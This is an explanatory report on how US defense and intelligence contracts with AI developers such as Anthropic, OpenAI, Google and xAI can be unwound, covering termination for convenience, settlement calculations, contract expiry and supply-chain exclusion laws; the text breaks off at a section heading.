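# How easily defense contracts with technology firms and AI developers can be unwound

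## What has to be unwound, and what counts as done

The United States armed forces and intelligence agencies buy artificial intelligence from private companies, including frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). No AI company had met the Pentagon's requirements for classified work until late 2024, when Anthropic did, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that by early 2026 national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

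The government can end almost any of its contracts when that is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. This right is called termination for convenience. The contractor gets a settlement that covers work done and costs incurred, but not future profit. The contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign, change and end the contract, can start the process alone. On paper, then, a defense agency can end its contract with an AI supplier about as quickly as the officer can write a termination letter.

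The letter ends only one agreement, and unwinding involves more than that. The same model may be running inside another company's software, under a contract that the officer never signed. Analysts may rely on it for their daily work. The developer may have hired people with security clearances and rented rooms that it needs only for classified customers.

### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest route is a direct contract between the agency and the developer under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The contract includes the standard clauses, including the one on termination. Agencies can also buy on terms that the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that all three branches could get Claude for $1. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts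 to Musk-owned company, other firms*, xAI had put its "Grok for Government" products on sale through GSA a month earlier.

The best-known AI awards used a different instrument, the other transaction agreement. Most of the FAR does not apply to these agreements, which are often for prototypes. The two sides negotiate their own terms, including the terms for ending the agreement.

An agency can also get a model through a cloud company that it already pays for computing. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) lists Anthropic among the developers that had partnered with cloud providers. These purchases are hard to spot from outside. HigherGov's *Delivery Order W519TC25FA214*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, records a $3.7 million order that the Pentagon placed with Google in September 2025 under its shared cloud contract,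 the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The entry is coded as computing and hosting services, and a model bought through a cloud company would appear as a similar order.

The last route is a subcontract, in which a company supplies a prime contractor, the firm that contracts with the government. The Defense Department came to use Claude widely because Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work, agreed to build the model into its own technology, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The government has no contract of its own with a subcontractor, so it has to work through the prime to remove the model.

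Anthropic came in through several of these routes at once: a prototype agreement, the Palantir integration, the $1 offer and, according to the *Guide*, a separate Pentagon use for analyzing imagery and other intelligence. Any exit therefore has to start with a list of these arrangements, which the government may not be well placed to make. GAO, Congress's auditor, had to recommend that the Defense Department and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons from their AI purchases systematically, and all four agreed.

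### What a $200 million award is worth

News stories about defense contracts usually quote the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under the contract. The obligated amount, which is the money the government has legally committed so far, can be far smaller. An option is the government's right to extend a contract on agreed terms. If the government does not use the option, the contract expires.

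The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists a five-year option, worth up to $450 million, that the government exercised with Stryker, a medical equipment maker. It also lists a $464 million contract for Alutiiq to maintain an Air Force base, with $15,000 obligated at the start.

The same page lists three AI awards, to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. Each is a fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreement with a stated value of $200 million, of which the department obligated $1,999,998, or about one percent. OpenAI had received an award of the same type and size a month before. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) named the four winners as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the day the three awards were announced. xAI therefore appears to contract through AIQ Phase, although neither announcement links the two.

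Little seems to have changed since, at least on the public record. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, which covers the OpenAI award, shows total obligations still at $2.0 million as of March 31, 2026. By then, amendments had raised the award's recorded potential value by one dollar and moved its end date from June 2026 to June 2027. The database's August 2025 entries for the other three awards, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase, also show $2.0 million each, with end dates in July 2027. The original announcements estimated completion in July 2026, but Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year one from the outset.

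The four contracts have combined ceilings of $800 million, but public records show only about $8 million committed. Classified orders or separate contracts might not appear in these records, so the true sums could be larger. Based on the public figures, treating a contract's $200 million ceiling as the cost of leaving overstates that cost by a factor of about a hundred.

### The agreements through 2026

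The prototype awards expanded without much visible money. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from more than 400 pages of contract papers that a news site obtained by suing the government, which are the basis of The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that let the military use its models on classified networks, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported the deal the next day. The classified deployment is built on the 2025 prototype agreement, so ending that agreement would presumably remove the legal basis for the deployment as well.

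Google reached its own deal with the Pentagon in April (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). On May 1, the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the War Department, announced the broadest set of agreements so far, with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The morning's announcement listed seven companies, and Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). xAI is included as part of SpaceX (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

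Anthropic is missing. In March, after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use, the department had designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain purchases. One federal court found the designation unlawful in August, and another upheld a parallel one in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*).

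The department runs its own portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini first. Grok and ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT joined only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By late September the portal had about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

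The intelligence agencies are harder to track. In June 2026, three months after the designation, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about six of the company's engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

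Two smaller deals also belong on the list. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows a one-year agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command for training on an AI platform. In September 2026, GSA announced discounted access to ChatGPT for the whole government, with prices fixed for more than two years.

| Signed or announced | Company | Agreement | Public money figure | Listed end | Source |
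|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Prototype agreement, extended to classified networks in February 2026 | $2.0m obligated | June 2027 | HigherGov |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Prototype agreement | $2.0m obligated | July 2027 | HigherGov |
| July 2025 | Google | Prototype agreement | $2.0m obligated | July 2027 | HigherGov |
| July 2025 | xAI (apparently as AIQ Phase) | Prototype agreement | $2.0m obligated | July 2027 | HigherGov |
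| August 2025 | Anthropic | Government-wide offer | $1 | None listed | GSA |
| September 2025 | Google | Cloud order | $3.7m obligated | September 2026 | HigherGov |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Cyber Command training | $3.5m obligated | October 2026 | HigherGov |
| May 2026 | Eight companies | Use on classified networks | None announced | None announced | War Department |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Government-wide discount | Varies with use | After more than two years | GSA |

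The listed end dates of the cloud order and the Cyber Command agreement had passed by December 2026. Unless the agencies extended them, both are legally over.

### Three tests

"Over" can mean several things, and officials and companies tend to pick the meaning that suits them. Three questions keep the meanings apart.

1. Has the legal obligation ended? It has when neither side owes the other any further work or orders, even if they are still arguing about the settlement.
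2. Has use of the product ended, including inside other firms' systems?
3. Could each side now do without the other? A side passes if it could turn down the other's next offer without losing a function or an income that it needs.

The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. A Fleet Repair Agency buys a model from a developer called Corvid to read ships' maintenance logs. The contract has a ceiling of $60 million, of which the agency has obligated $3 million. On a Monday, the contracting officer terminates the contract for convenience. By that evening, Corvid has nothing left to deliver and the agency has nothing left to order, so the unwinding meets the first test within a day.

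That same evening, the model is still running in a prime contractor's scheduling software through a cloud account. The agency finds out from an invoice three weeks later, and the second test is met once the prime has taken the model out, which takes five months.

Three years on, the third test fails on both sides. The agency has a replacement model, but it has authorization to operate (the formal security approval a system needs before it may run on a government network) for only two of five ship classes. For the other three, staff read the logs by hand and repairs run late, so the agency would take Corvid back if it offered. Corvid would be glad to return, because the agency used to bring in 40% of its revenue and Corvid has replaced half of that. It is also still paying rent on a secure building.

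An agency can pass the tests in a different order. One that already runs two interchangeable models can pass its half of the third test before it has ended anything. The Pentagon was not in that position with Claude. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The May 2026 announcement accordingly promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

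### What holds the two sides together

Lock-in occurs when a party stays with a supplier or customer it would otherwise leave, because moving would take too much money or time or reduce performance too much. Economists call these losses switching costs. Much of the switching cost depends on asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. Asset specificity is very low for a laptop and high for a model tuned on classified maintenance logs. In defense AI, highly specific investments come from four main sources.

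Mission-specific products are the most obvious thing to unwind. Anthropic built Claude Gov models for national security customers. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". That heading remains in the February 2026 amendment, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The four 2025 agreements also allow the Pentagon to share test datasets, mission briefings and AI plans with the developers, who advise it on AI strategy. An agency can ask for its datasets back, but the developer's staff keep what they learned. This work ties the agency to the developer because the agency would have to repeat it with a replacement. It also ties the developer to the agency, to the extent that no other customer wants the result.

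Ending a contract also affects staff with security clearances. OpenAI's amendment provides for company engineers inside military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. If the contract ends, an agency that relies on these engineers loses them, and the company is left with employees whose scarcest qualification is a clearance for work it no longer has.

The burden of classified facilities falls mostly on the company. It needs a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that it may have access to classified information. It may also need secure rooms. It can avoid some of this expense by working through a firm that has already paid for them. Palantir hosted Claude inside secure military networks, so Palantir presumably made part of the investment. The need for these facilities also constrains the government when only a few suppliers have them.

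Revenue is the company's most direct tie to the contract, but $2 million of obligated money is a small amount for a frontier AI developer. A developer that had hired and built in expectation of the full $200 million would find it harder to leave. Revenue can also make it hard for the government to leave, if a specialist supplier would close without the government's orders and the agency has no other supplier.

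## Terminating a contract for the government's convenience

A private company that ends a contract early when the supplier is not at fault usually owes the profit the supplier would have made on the remaining work. When the US government terminates a contract for convenience, it owes profit only on the work already done, and the contractor has no equivalent right to end the contract.

### From wartime supply to a standard clause

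The government has always been able to end a contract early, but originally this was a breach, and the government owed damages. Termination for convenience, which avoids a breach, grew out of wars, because armies no longer needed all the supplies they had ordered once the fighting stopped. In *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. the United States* (1996), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most federal contract disputes, traced the practice to Army regulations of 1863 that allowed the Army's Commissary-General to decide when a contract for food supplies would end.

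Lawyers usually trace the right to the Supreme Court's 1876 decision in *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Company*. Corliss had been building machinery for Navy ships under Civil War contracts, and in 1869 the Navy suspended the work because the war was over. The company offered either to keep the unfinished machinery and take $150,000, or to hand it over for $259,068. The Navy chose to take the machinery, and Corliss delivered nearly all of it, but the government then contested the agreement in court. The justices sided with the company. They reasoned that a Navy secretary who could sign contracts must also be able to suspend them when the public interest required it, and to agree on a price for the work already done.

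The government lost the Corliss case, which established its power to terminate contracts for convenience. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience*, a 2015 report for Congress, describes the company as objecting to the suspension and to the reduced payment. According to the opinion, however, the company itself proposed the reduced figure, and the government appealed. Because both sides had agreed to the deal, the case is weaker support for a one-sided right to terminate than its reputation suggests.

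Later wars did more to establish the practice. The government cancelled contracts in bulk after the First World War, and Congress passed laws in 1919 and 1944 to govern how such cancellations were settled. Federal purchasing rules offered an optional termination clause in 1964 and required one in most contracts by 1967. By then the clause's purpose had shifted from ending war production to sharing risk. The court explained in *Maxima Corporation v. The United States* that the clause makes the contractor bear part of the risk of unexpected changes in circumstances.

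The current clause for most fixed-price contracts, *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), lets the government end all or part of the work if the contracting officer decides that termination is "in the Government's interest".

Leaving the clause out of a contract does not necessarily protect the contractor. G.L. Christian and Associates had contracted to build housing at Fort Polk in Louisiana before the Army decided to deactivate the post. The contract had no termination clause, so the company sued for its lost profit. In 1963 the Court of Claims, a forerunner of the Federal Circuit, read the clause into the contract anyway, because federal regulations required it and because the court considered termination for convenience a "deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy". This rule, known as the Christian doctrine, depends on a regulation that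 requires the clause, so it is a weaker argument for other transaction agreements, where the parties negotiate their own exit terms.

### Bad faith and abuse of discretion

The FAR does not define the government's interest, and courts have read the phrase very broadly. By the Congressional Research Service's count, they have accepted terminations because:

- the agency no longer needed the work, or wanted to do it in-house
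- the contractor had refused a modification
- the business relationship had deteriorated
- there were doubts about whether the award was proper
- the agency wanted to avoid a dispute with Congress
- the work was proving impossible or too expensive

A developer that refused to relax its limits on military use would probably give an agency two grounds for termination: its refusal to modify the contract and the damaged working relationship.

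One of the few limits on termination for convenience comes from *Torncello v. United States*, which the Court of Claims decided in 1982. A company called Soledad had a contract to maintain the grounds of six Navy housing projects around San Diego. The court read the contract as requiring the Navy to give Soledad all of its pest control work, at $500 a call. Soledad had set the price high because the item covered everything from rodents to plant disease. The Navy turned out to need only gopher control, which normally cost much less, so it gave the jobs to its own public works department, which had lost the bidding for the contract but had quoted less for pest control. Soledad offered to deal with gophers for $35 a call, but it still got no calls and later went bankrupt.

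The Navy had never terminated anything, but it argued that because it could have terminated the pest control item, the court should treat it as having done so. Courts sometimes accept this argument, which they call constructive termination, and an appeals board had accepted it here. Soledad would therefore get nothing, because it had done no pest control to be paid for. The Court of Claims rejected the argument, reasoning that a contract needs promises from both sides and that a party has promised nothing if it can drop all its obligations without paying anything. The Navy had also known about the lower price when it signed.

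Several of the judges wanted to go further and bar the government from terminating a contract unless circumstances had changed since the award. That test would have given contractors real protection. Some lower courts began to apply it, but the Federal Circuit rejected it in Krygoski.

Krygoski had won a $414,696 contract from the Army Corps of Engineers to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site in Michigan. It then found asbestos in the floor tiles. Working from drawings, the Corps estimated that removing the tiles would add about $320,000, decided that such a large change called for new bids, and terminated the contract. Krygoski bid again at $1.2 million and came sixth. The winner finished the job for about $543,000. The Corps had also badly overestimated the amount of tile to remove, which turned out to be about 9,000 square feet rather than 36,000.

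The trial court awarded Krygoski $1.46 million, including lost profit. The Federal Circuit reversed because the officer had a reasonable basis for terminating, even though the estimate was off. It applied the rule that a termination stands unless the contractor proves bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. Courts presume that officials act conscientiously, and the judges acknowledged that contractors have rarely overcome that presumption. Torncello now bars the government only from signing a contract it already intends to break and then relying on the clause.

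The court justified such a lenient test partly on the practical grounds that competition laws discourage officers from shopping around after an award, and that an officer with an adequate contractor has no reason to start again. This is probably right about an officer acting alone, but it is less reassuring when a cabinet secretary gives the instruction, as happened in 2025.

### From the notice to the final payment

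The process starts with a written notice, which can go by email if the system confirms receipt. The notice must identify the clause, the effective date and how much of the contract is ending. *FAR Overhaul* sets out these requirements. It is the plain-language version of the termination rules that the FAR Council, which maintains the FAR, posted as part of a rewrite of the whole FAR that began in 2025. The officer should use a settlement in which neither side pays anything, instead of a notice, if the contractor would accept one and holds no government property. An officer can reverse a termination if the government still needs the work and the contractor consents in writing.

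After receiving the notice, the contractor must stop the terminated work, place no new orders for it and end the related subcontracts. Each subcontractor must claim compensation from the company that hired it. The same would apply to a developer whose model is part of the software a prime contractor supplies to an agency.

A termination contracting officer then handles the settlement. Within 30 days, this officer should estimate how much money the settlement will require and recommend releasing the rest. That release is the first real saving from a termination, and it can only come from money the agency has already obligated.

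On a hardware contract, the company must next inventory its parts, materials and half-finished work so that the government can decide what to take and what to sell. A software contract leaves much less to inventory, but the standard clause also covers any completed or partly completed plans, drawings and information that the company would have had to deliver. On an AI contract, this might include test results and integration documents, but probably not the model itself unless the contract required its delivery.

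The contractor then submits a settlement proposal with its costs, its settlements with subcontractors and the profit it requests. The costs can include reasonable accounting and legal expenses for preparing the proposal. If the contractor misses the deadline without having asked for an extension, the officer may set the amount from the available information, and the contractor loses its right to appeal.

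*Subpart 49.2*, the part of the FAR on fixed-price settlements, calls business judgment, as opposed to strict accounting, "the heart of a settlement". The parties can negotiate a total without agreeing on each item in it. Under the existing rules, government auditors must review proposals above a dollar threshold, but their reports are only advisory. A contractor short of cash can ask for partial payments in the meantime, which can cover up to 90% of most of its own costs but generally none of its profit on unfinished work.

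If negotiations fail, the officer gives the contractor at least 15 days to send in evidence and then decides the amount alone. The contractor can take that decision to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or to the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The rules call for quick settlement but set no deadline.

The FAR Council has proposed much shorter deadlines for contractors. The table combines figures from Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) and the National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026). All periods run from the termination.

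| Step | Existing rule | Proposed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor's settlement proposal (recommended) | 6 months | 30 days |
| Inventory schedules | 120 days | 60 days |
| Request for more time on inventory | 120 days | 30 days |
| Contractor's settlement proposal | 1 year | 90 days |
| Request for more time on the proposal | 1 year | 60 days |
| Government audit | Mandatory above a dollar threshold | Officer decides according to risk |

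These figures were still proposals in late September 2026. By then the council had started eight of the twelve rulemakings that will replace the FAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council's latest proposals gave no date for final rules, but nearly all agencies had already adopted the 2025 model text. A contract signed with the older clause presumably keeps its one-year deadline after the rules change, unless the parties amend it.

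OMB (2026), the White House budget office, argues that auditing settlements according to risk is already saving months on simpler ones. The lawyers at Inside Government Contracts doubt that the new deadlines will save as much time as the council hopes. Contractors would have to supply the same information, including final figures from subcontractors, in a quarter of the time. Some would estimate missing figures, which could expose them to fraud claims, and others would ask for extensions. These problems seem most likely for a shipbuilder with layers of suppliers. An AI developer with few subcontractors and no inventory could probably meet a 90-day deadline.

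### What the settlement pays

For example, a company might agree to build a planning system for $40 million, expecting to spend a total of $36 million and make a profit of $4 million, or 11.1% of cost. The agency terminates the contract after the company has spent $15 million. By then, the company has received $10 million in progress payments and delivered no finished items. It then spends $0.5 million on the settlement.

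The company recovers its $15 million plus $1.67 million in profit at the expected rate. The settlement expenses, which earn no profit, bring the total to $17.17 million. Subtracting the $10 million already paid leaves $7.17 million.

Now suppose the project would have cost $50 million in total. The company would have lost $10 million, and the settlement should not cover that loss. The officer therefore allows no profit and multiplies the costs by the ratio of the contract price to the expected total cost (40/50, or 0.8), which reduces the $15 million to $12 million.

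| $ million | Expected total cost of 36 | Expected total cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs so far | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Profit at 11.1% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Loss adjustment | 0 | −3.00 |
| Settlement expenses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total settlement | 17.17 | 12.50 |
| Already paid | −10.00 | −10.00 |
| Still owed | 7.17 | 2.50 |

The company has done the same work and spent the same amount in both columns, yet the final payment differs by $4.67 million. The entire difference comes from the estimate of what the unfinished work would have cost, so the two sides have an obvious reason to dispute it. If the expected total cost were exactly $40 million, the company would get neither a profit nor a loss adjustment, and the agency would still owe $5.5 million.

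The profit rate is negotiable too. *Subpart 49.2* allows any reasonable method, and the rate the contractor would have earned is only one of nine factors. Others include the difficulty of the work and the risk the contractor took. Excluding settlement expenses, the contractor cannot receive more in total than the contract price, and both columns are well below that limit.

If the termination in the first column had been a breach, the company could have claimed its full $4 million profit rather than $1.67 million. The clause therefore saves the government $2.33 million, or about 6% of the price, but most of the saving from ending the contract comes from not buying the remaining work.

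Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government agrees to pay the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. On termination, it pays the allowable costs to date and a share of the fee based on the work done. It makes no loss adjustment, because it already bore most of the risk of an overrun.

Commercial contracts are simpler still, and suit an agency that subscribes to a model much as a private company would. Under *12.403 Termination*, the contractor is paid a percentage of the price equal to the percentage of the work it has done, plus any charges it can show resulted directly from the termination. It can prove those charges with its ordinary records, and the termination gives the government no right to audit the contractor.

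Suppose an agency pays $24 million for a one-year subscription and ends it after five months. The developer could claim five-twelfths of the price, or $10 million. If it had also reserved computing capacity for the agency and could not get out of a $1 million commitment, it could claim that too, for a total of $11 million. It would lose the other seven months of revenue, $14 million, offset only by the $1 million in charges. An agency that had paid for the whole year in advance would expect $13 million back. The developer might object that it did most of the work during setup, so five months of service represents more than five-twelfths of the job. *Recommendation 03*, a 2018 proposal for reforming defense purchasing, pointed out that contracting officers may tailor the termination terms of a commercial contract, so the parties can settle that argument in advance.

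These rules apply when the contractor has done nothing wrong. If it has failed to deliver or is about to fail, the government can terminate for default, which is called termination for cause in commercial contracts. The contractor can then owe money. The government's preferred remedy under a commercial contract is to buy a similar product elsewhere and charge the first supplier for the extra cost. Before terminating for a reason other than late delivery, the officer must send a notice that gives the contractor a chance to fix the problem.

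Terminating for default is less risky for the government than it looks, because a court that later finds the contractor was not in default will typically convert the termination into one for convenience. The government then owes an ordinary settlement instead of damages for breach.

### The JEDI cloud contract

The best-known technology contract the Pentagon has terminated is the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, which was meant to give the whole department a single cloud provider. Microsoft won it in October 2019. The contract had a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years but guaranteed Microsoft only $1 million in orders.

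Amazon sued within weeks, arguing that President Trump's hostility toward the company had tainted the decision. In February 2020 a judge ordered the department to stop work on JEDI while the case continued. The Pentagon reviewed the bids again and confirmed its choice that September. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's claims of political interference, which left the department facing a long case over a contract it could not use.

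The Defense Department announced the termination of the JEDI cloud contract on July 6, 2021. The official reason was that JEDI no longer met the department's needs, because those needs had evolved and the cloud industry had advanced. Courts readily accept that reason. Doubts about the original award would also have been acceptable grounds, but citing them would have meant conceding something to Amazon. The announcement gave no figure for a settlement with Microsoft. Microsoft was guaranteed a minimum of $1 million and had almost no time to perform the work, so it could hardly have claimed more than a tiny fraction of the contract's ceiling.

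The JEDI contract lasted about 20 months, and a court order froze it for nearly 17 of them. Replacing it took roughly another year and a half. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Terminating JEDI was quicker than replacing it, and easier than most terminations because the lawsuit had kept the department from moving much onto it.

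### The 2025 terminations

The Pentagon used the power much more widely in 2025. In a March 20 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to programs, contracts and grants worth about $580 million, including a personnel software project that was years late and $280 million over budget. A second memo on April 10 targeted consulting and IT contracts with firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and Booz Allen Hamilton. Hegseth valued those contracts at $5.1 billion and estimated the savings at nearly $4 billion.

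The memo's reasons were conventional and would have given a contractor little evidence of bad faith. Civilian employees could do some of the consulting work. The Air Force was paying Accenture to resell cloud services that it could buy more directly, and the research agency DARPA was paying for an IT help desk that duplicated one elsewhere in the department.

The savings are harder to assess. The April memo did not estimate what the settlements would cost, and nobody could have known the final figure at the time, because a contractor that lost its contract that month under the standard fixed-price clause had until April 2026 to submit its settlement proposal. The department would also have to pay the employees who took over the work. The $4 billion was therefore a forecast of spending avoided, before subtracting at least these two costs.

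In the $40 million example, an official might announce a saving of $40 million. The agency would have paid $17.17 million in total, so it would have saved $22.83 million, or 57% of the announced figure. That contract had a firm price, and the gap between announced and actual savings is far wider when officials calculate from a contract's ceiling instead.

Politico found such a gap in August 2025, when it examined savings claimed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the office behind the administration's wider cuts. Of the $32.7 billion in claimed savings from cancelled contracts that Politico could check, about $1.4 billion was real. Much of the difference arose because the office counted the contracts' ceilings, the most that agencies could have spent under them. Politico's figures cover the whole government, so they don't show how much of Hegseth's $4 billion was real. The same error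 would be easy to make with the AI prototype awards, because their ceilings far exceed the money committed.

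## Ending it by other legal routes: expiry, negotiated terms and excluding the supplier

Most contracts expire on their own, so an official who can wait often doesn't need a termination notice or a settlement. Removing a supplier from every contract at once, including other companies' contracts, requires a stronger power than termination. The Pentagon used that power against Anthropic in 2026, although it had quieter options.

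### Letting the contract run out

Many federal service contracts last one year, followed by several option years. The contracting officer can decline an option without justifying the decision, but can use one only after establishing that the agency still needs the service, has money for it and could not do better by buying another way. The usual clause requires the government to notify the contractor, typically 60 days before the contract ends, that it may extend the contract. An officer who misses that deadline generally needs the contractor's agreement to continue.

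If the government doesn't exercise its option to extend a contract, the contractor is paid only for the current year. Courts treat that decision as the government's to make, so a company that expected five years of work has no claim to the last four unless it can show something like bad faith.

Declining an option can leave the company worse off than terminating the contract would. Suppose Corvid, the developer in the earlier example, spends $2 million preparing its model for an agency and plans to recover the money at $400,000 a year over a base year and four option years. If the agency declines the first option, Corvid loses $1.6 million. If the agency had terminated the contract halfway through the first year, Corvid could have tried to claim its unrecovered preparation costs in the settlement. A careful contractor therefore charges for preparation in the first year.

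Some contracts only fix prices and terms, and the agency buys through separate orders. Once it has ordered the guaranteed minimum, it can stop ordering. Similarly, if most of the money in a prototype agreement is uncommitted, the agency can choose to commit no more. The Pentagon could have done this with Anthropic's agreement and let it run to its listed end in July 2027.

Letting a contract expire suits an official who has a replacement coming and no reason to hurry. The official doesn't have to explain the decision publicly, and the supplier has little to sue over. If the replacement is late, a common clause lets the agency extend services for up to six months. But expiry can mean a long wait. Anthropic's agreement had more than 16 months left when the dispute with the company came to a head in February 2026. Expiry also doesn't remove software that is already installed.

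The government may not drop a contractor to punish its speech, even if it does so quietly. The Supreme Court established this in 1996 in the case of Keen Umbehr, a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized the county commissioners. But a company would struggle to prove that motive if the official gave no reason for the decision.

### Exit terms in other transaction agreements

A typical other transaction agreement lets the government end it by giving written notice. If the government pays a fixed amount for each milestone, the company keeps the money for milestones the agency has accepted, and the two sides negotiate over unfinished ones. DARPA has long used model terms that let either side leave, after consulting the other, if it reasonably concludes that the results will not justify the cost.

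An official would use negotiated exit terms that set a clear notice period and price, since that leaves little to dispute. Vague terms are riskier because the Christian doctrine, under which courts read certain required clauses into government contracts that omit them, may not fill the gap.

An agency that abandons a prototype early may also have to hold a new competition if it changes its mind. The law lets an agency move from a successful prototype to full production without a new competition, provided it awarded the prototype competitively.

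### When the product belongs to a subcontractor

None of this helps much if the unwanted model is inside another company's product. Suppose the Fleet Repair Agency pays a prime contractor $30 million a year for scheduling software, and Corvid's model accounts for $600,000 of that. The agency could remove the model by terminating the prime's contract, but it would lose its scheduling software and owe a settlement on the whole contract, even though the model accounts for only 2% of the price. It could terminate only part of the contract, but that works best when the model is a separate item, and a prime usually sells the software as one package.

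The agency can act more precisely by changing the contract to require the same software without the model. Under a commercial contract, the prime contractor has to agree to the change and can ask for more money to rebuild the product. The agency then has to find every other prime that uses the model and repeat the negotiation with each one.

An exclusion order avoids those separate decisions, because one finding can cover every prime contractor. Government lawyers relied on this point in the Anthropic litigation, arguing that the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Rita Lin was unconvinced, pointing out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon had not given this reason when it acted. Existing rules also bar contractors from most subcontracts above $45,000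 with a company that the government has suspended or debarred, meaning banned from federal contracts, usually for misconduct.

The government's point was stronger than the ruling suggests. Debarment has its own grounds and procedures, which a dispute over contract terms does not obviously fit. The subcontracting rule also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not cover a prime contractor that used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The difficulty of reaching subcontractors explains why an agency might want an exclusion power, but it does not establish that the supplier poses the kind of risk the power requires.

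### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon used two such laws against Anthropic on the same day, March 3, 2026. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern that foreign intelligence services or other hostile groups could tamper with military technology. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agencies across the government can use it. The table is based on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling on the newer law, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

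| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of the agency |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, and the decision must specify the types of action it allows |
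| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless there is an urgent national security need |
| Contracts covered | Contracts and subcontracts involving national security systems | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for covered information technology |
| Challenge in court | An ordinary federal lawsuit, with possible limits | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

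National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Section 3252 does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its government work, so it would not cover a shipbuilder's use of Claude to draft office emails. It gives the defense secretary no power over other agencies' purchases.

Section 3252 has different safeguards. The secretary has to consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered. The department's own rules also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

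The secretary may also limit what the department discloses about a decision, which restricts challenges in court. An analysis in Lawfare argued that this restriction on challenges may protect only the decision to withhold information, not the exclusion itself. The question mattered little in Anthropic's case because the government put its whole record on the public docket.

Officials have the strongest reason to use section 3252 when they discover that a foreign-controlled supplier could tamper with a command system, especially if warning the supplier would be dangerous. Section 4713 suits a risk in an agency's wider information technology when there is time to hear the supplier's answer. Both are poor choices for an agency that just dislikes a supplier's terms and could buy from someone else.

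### How the Pentagon came to use both

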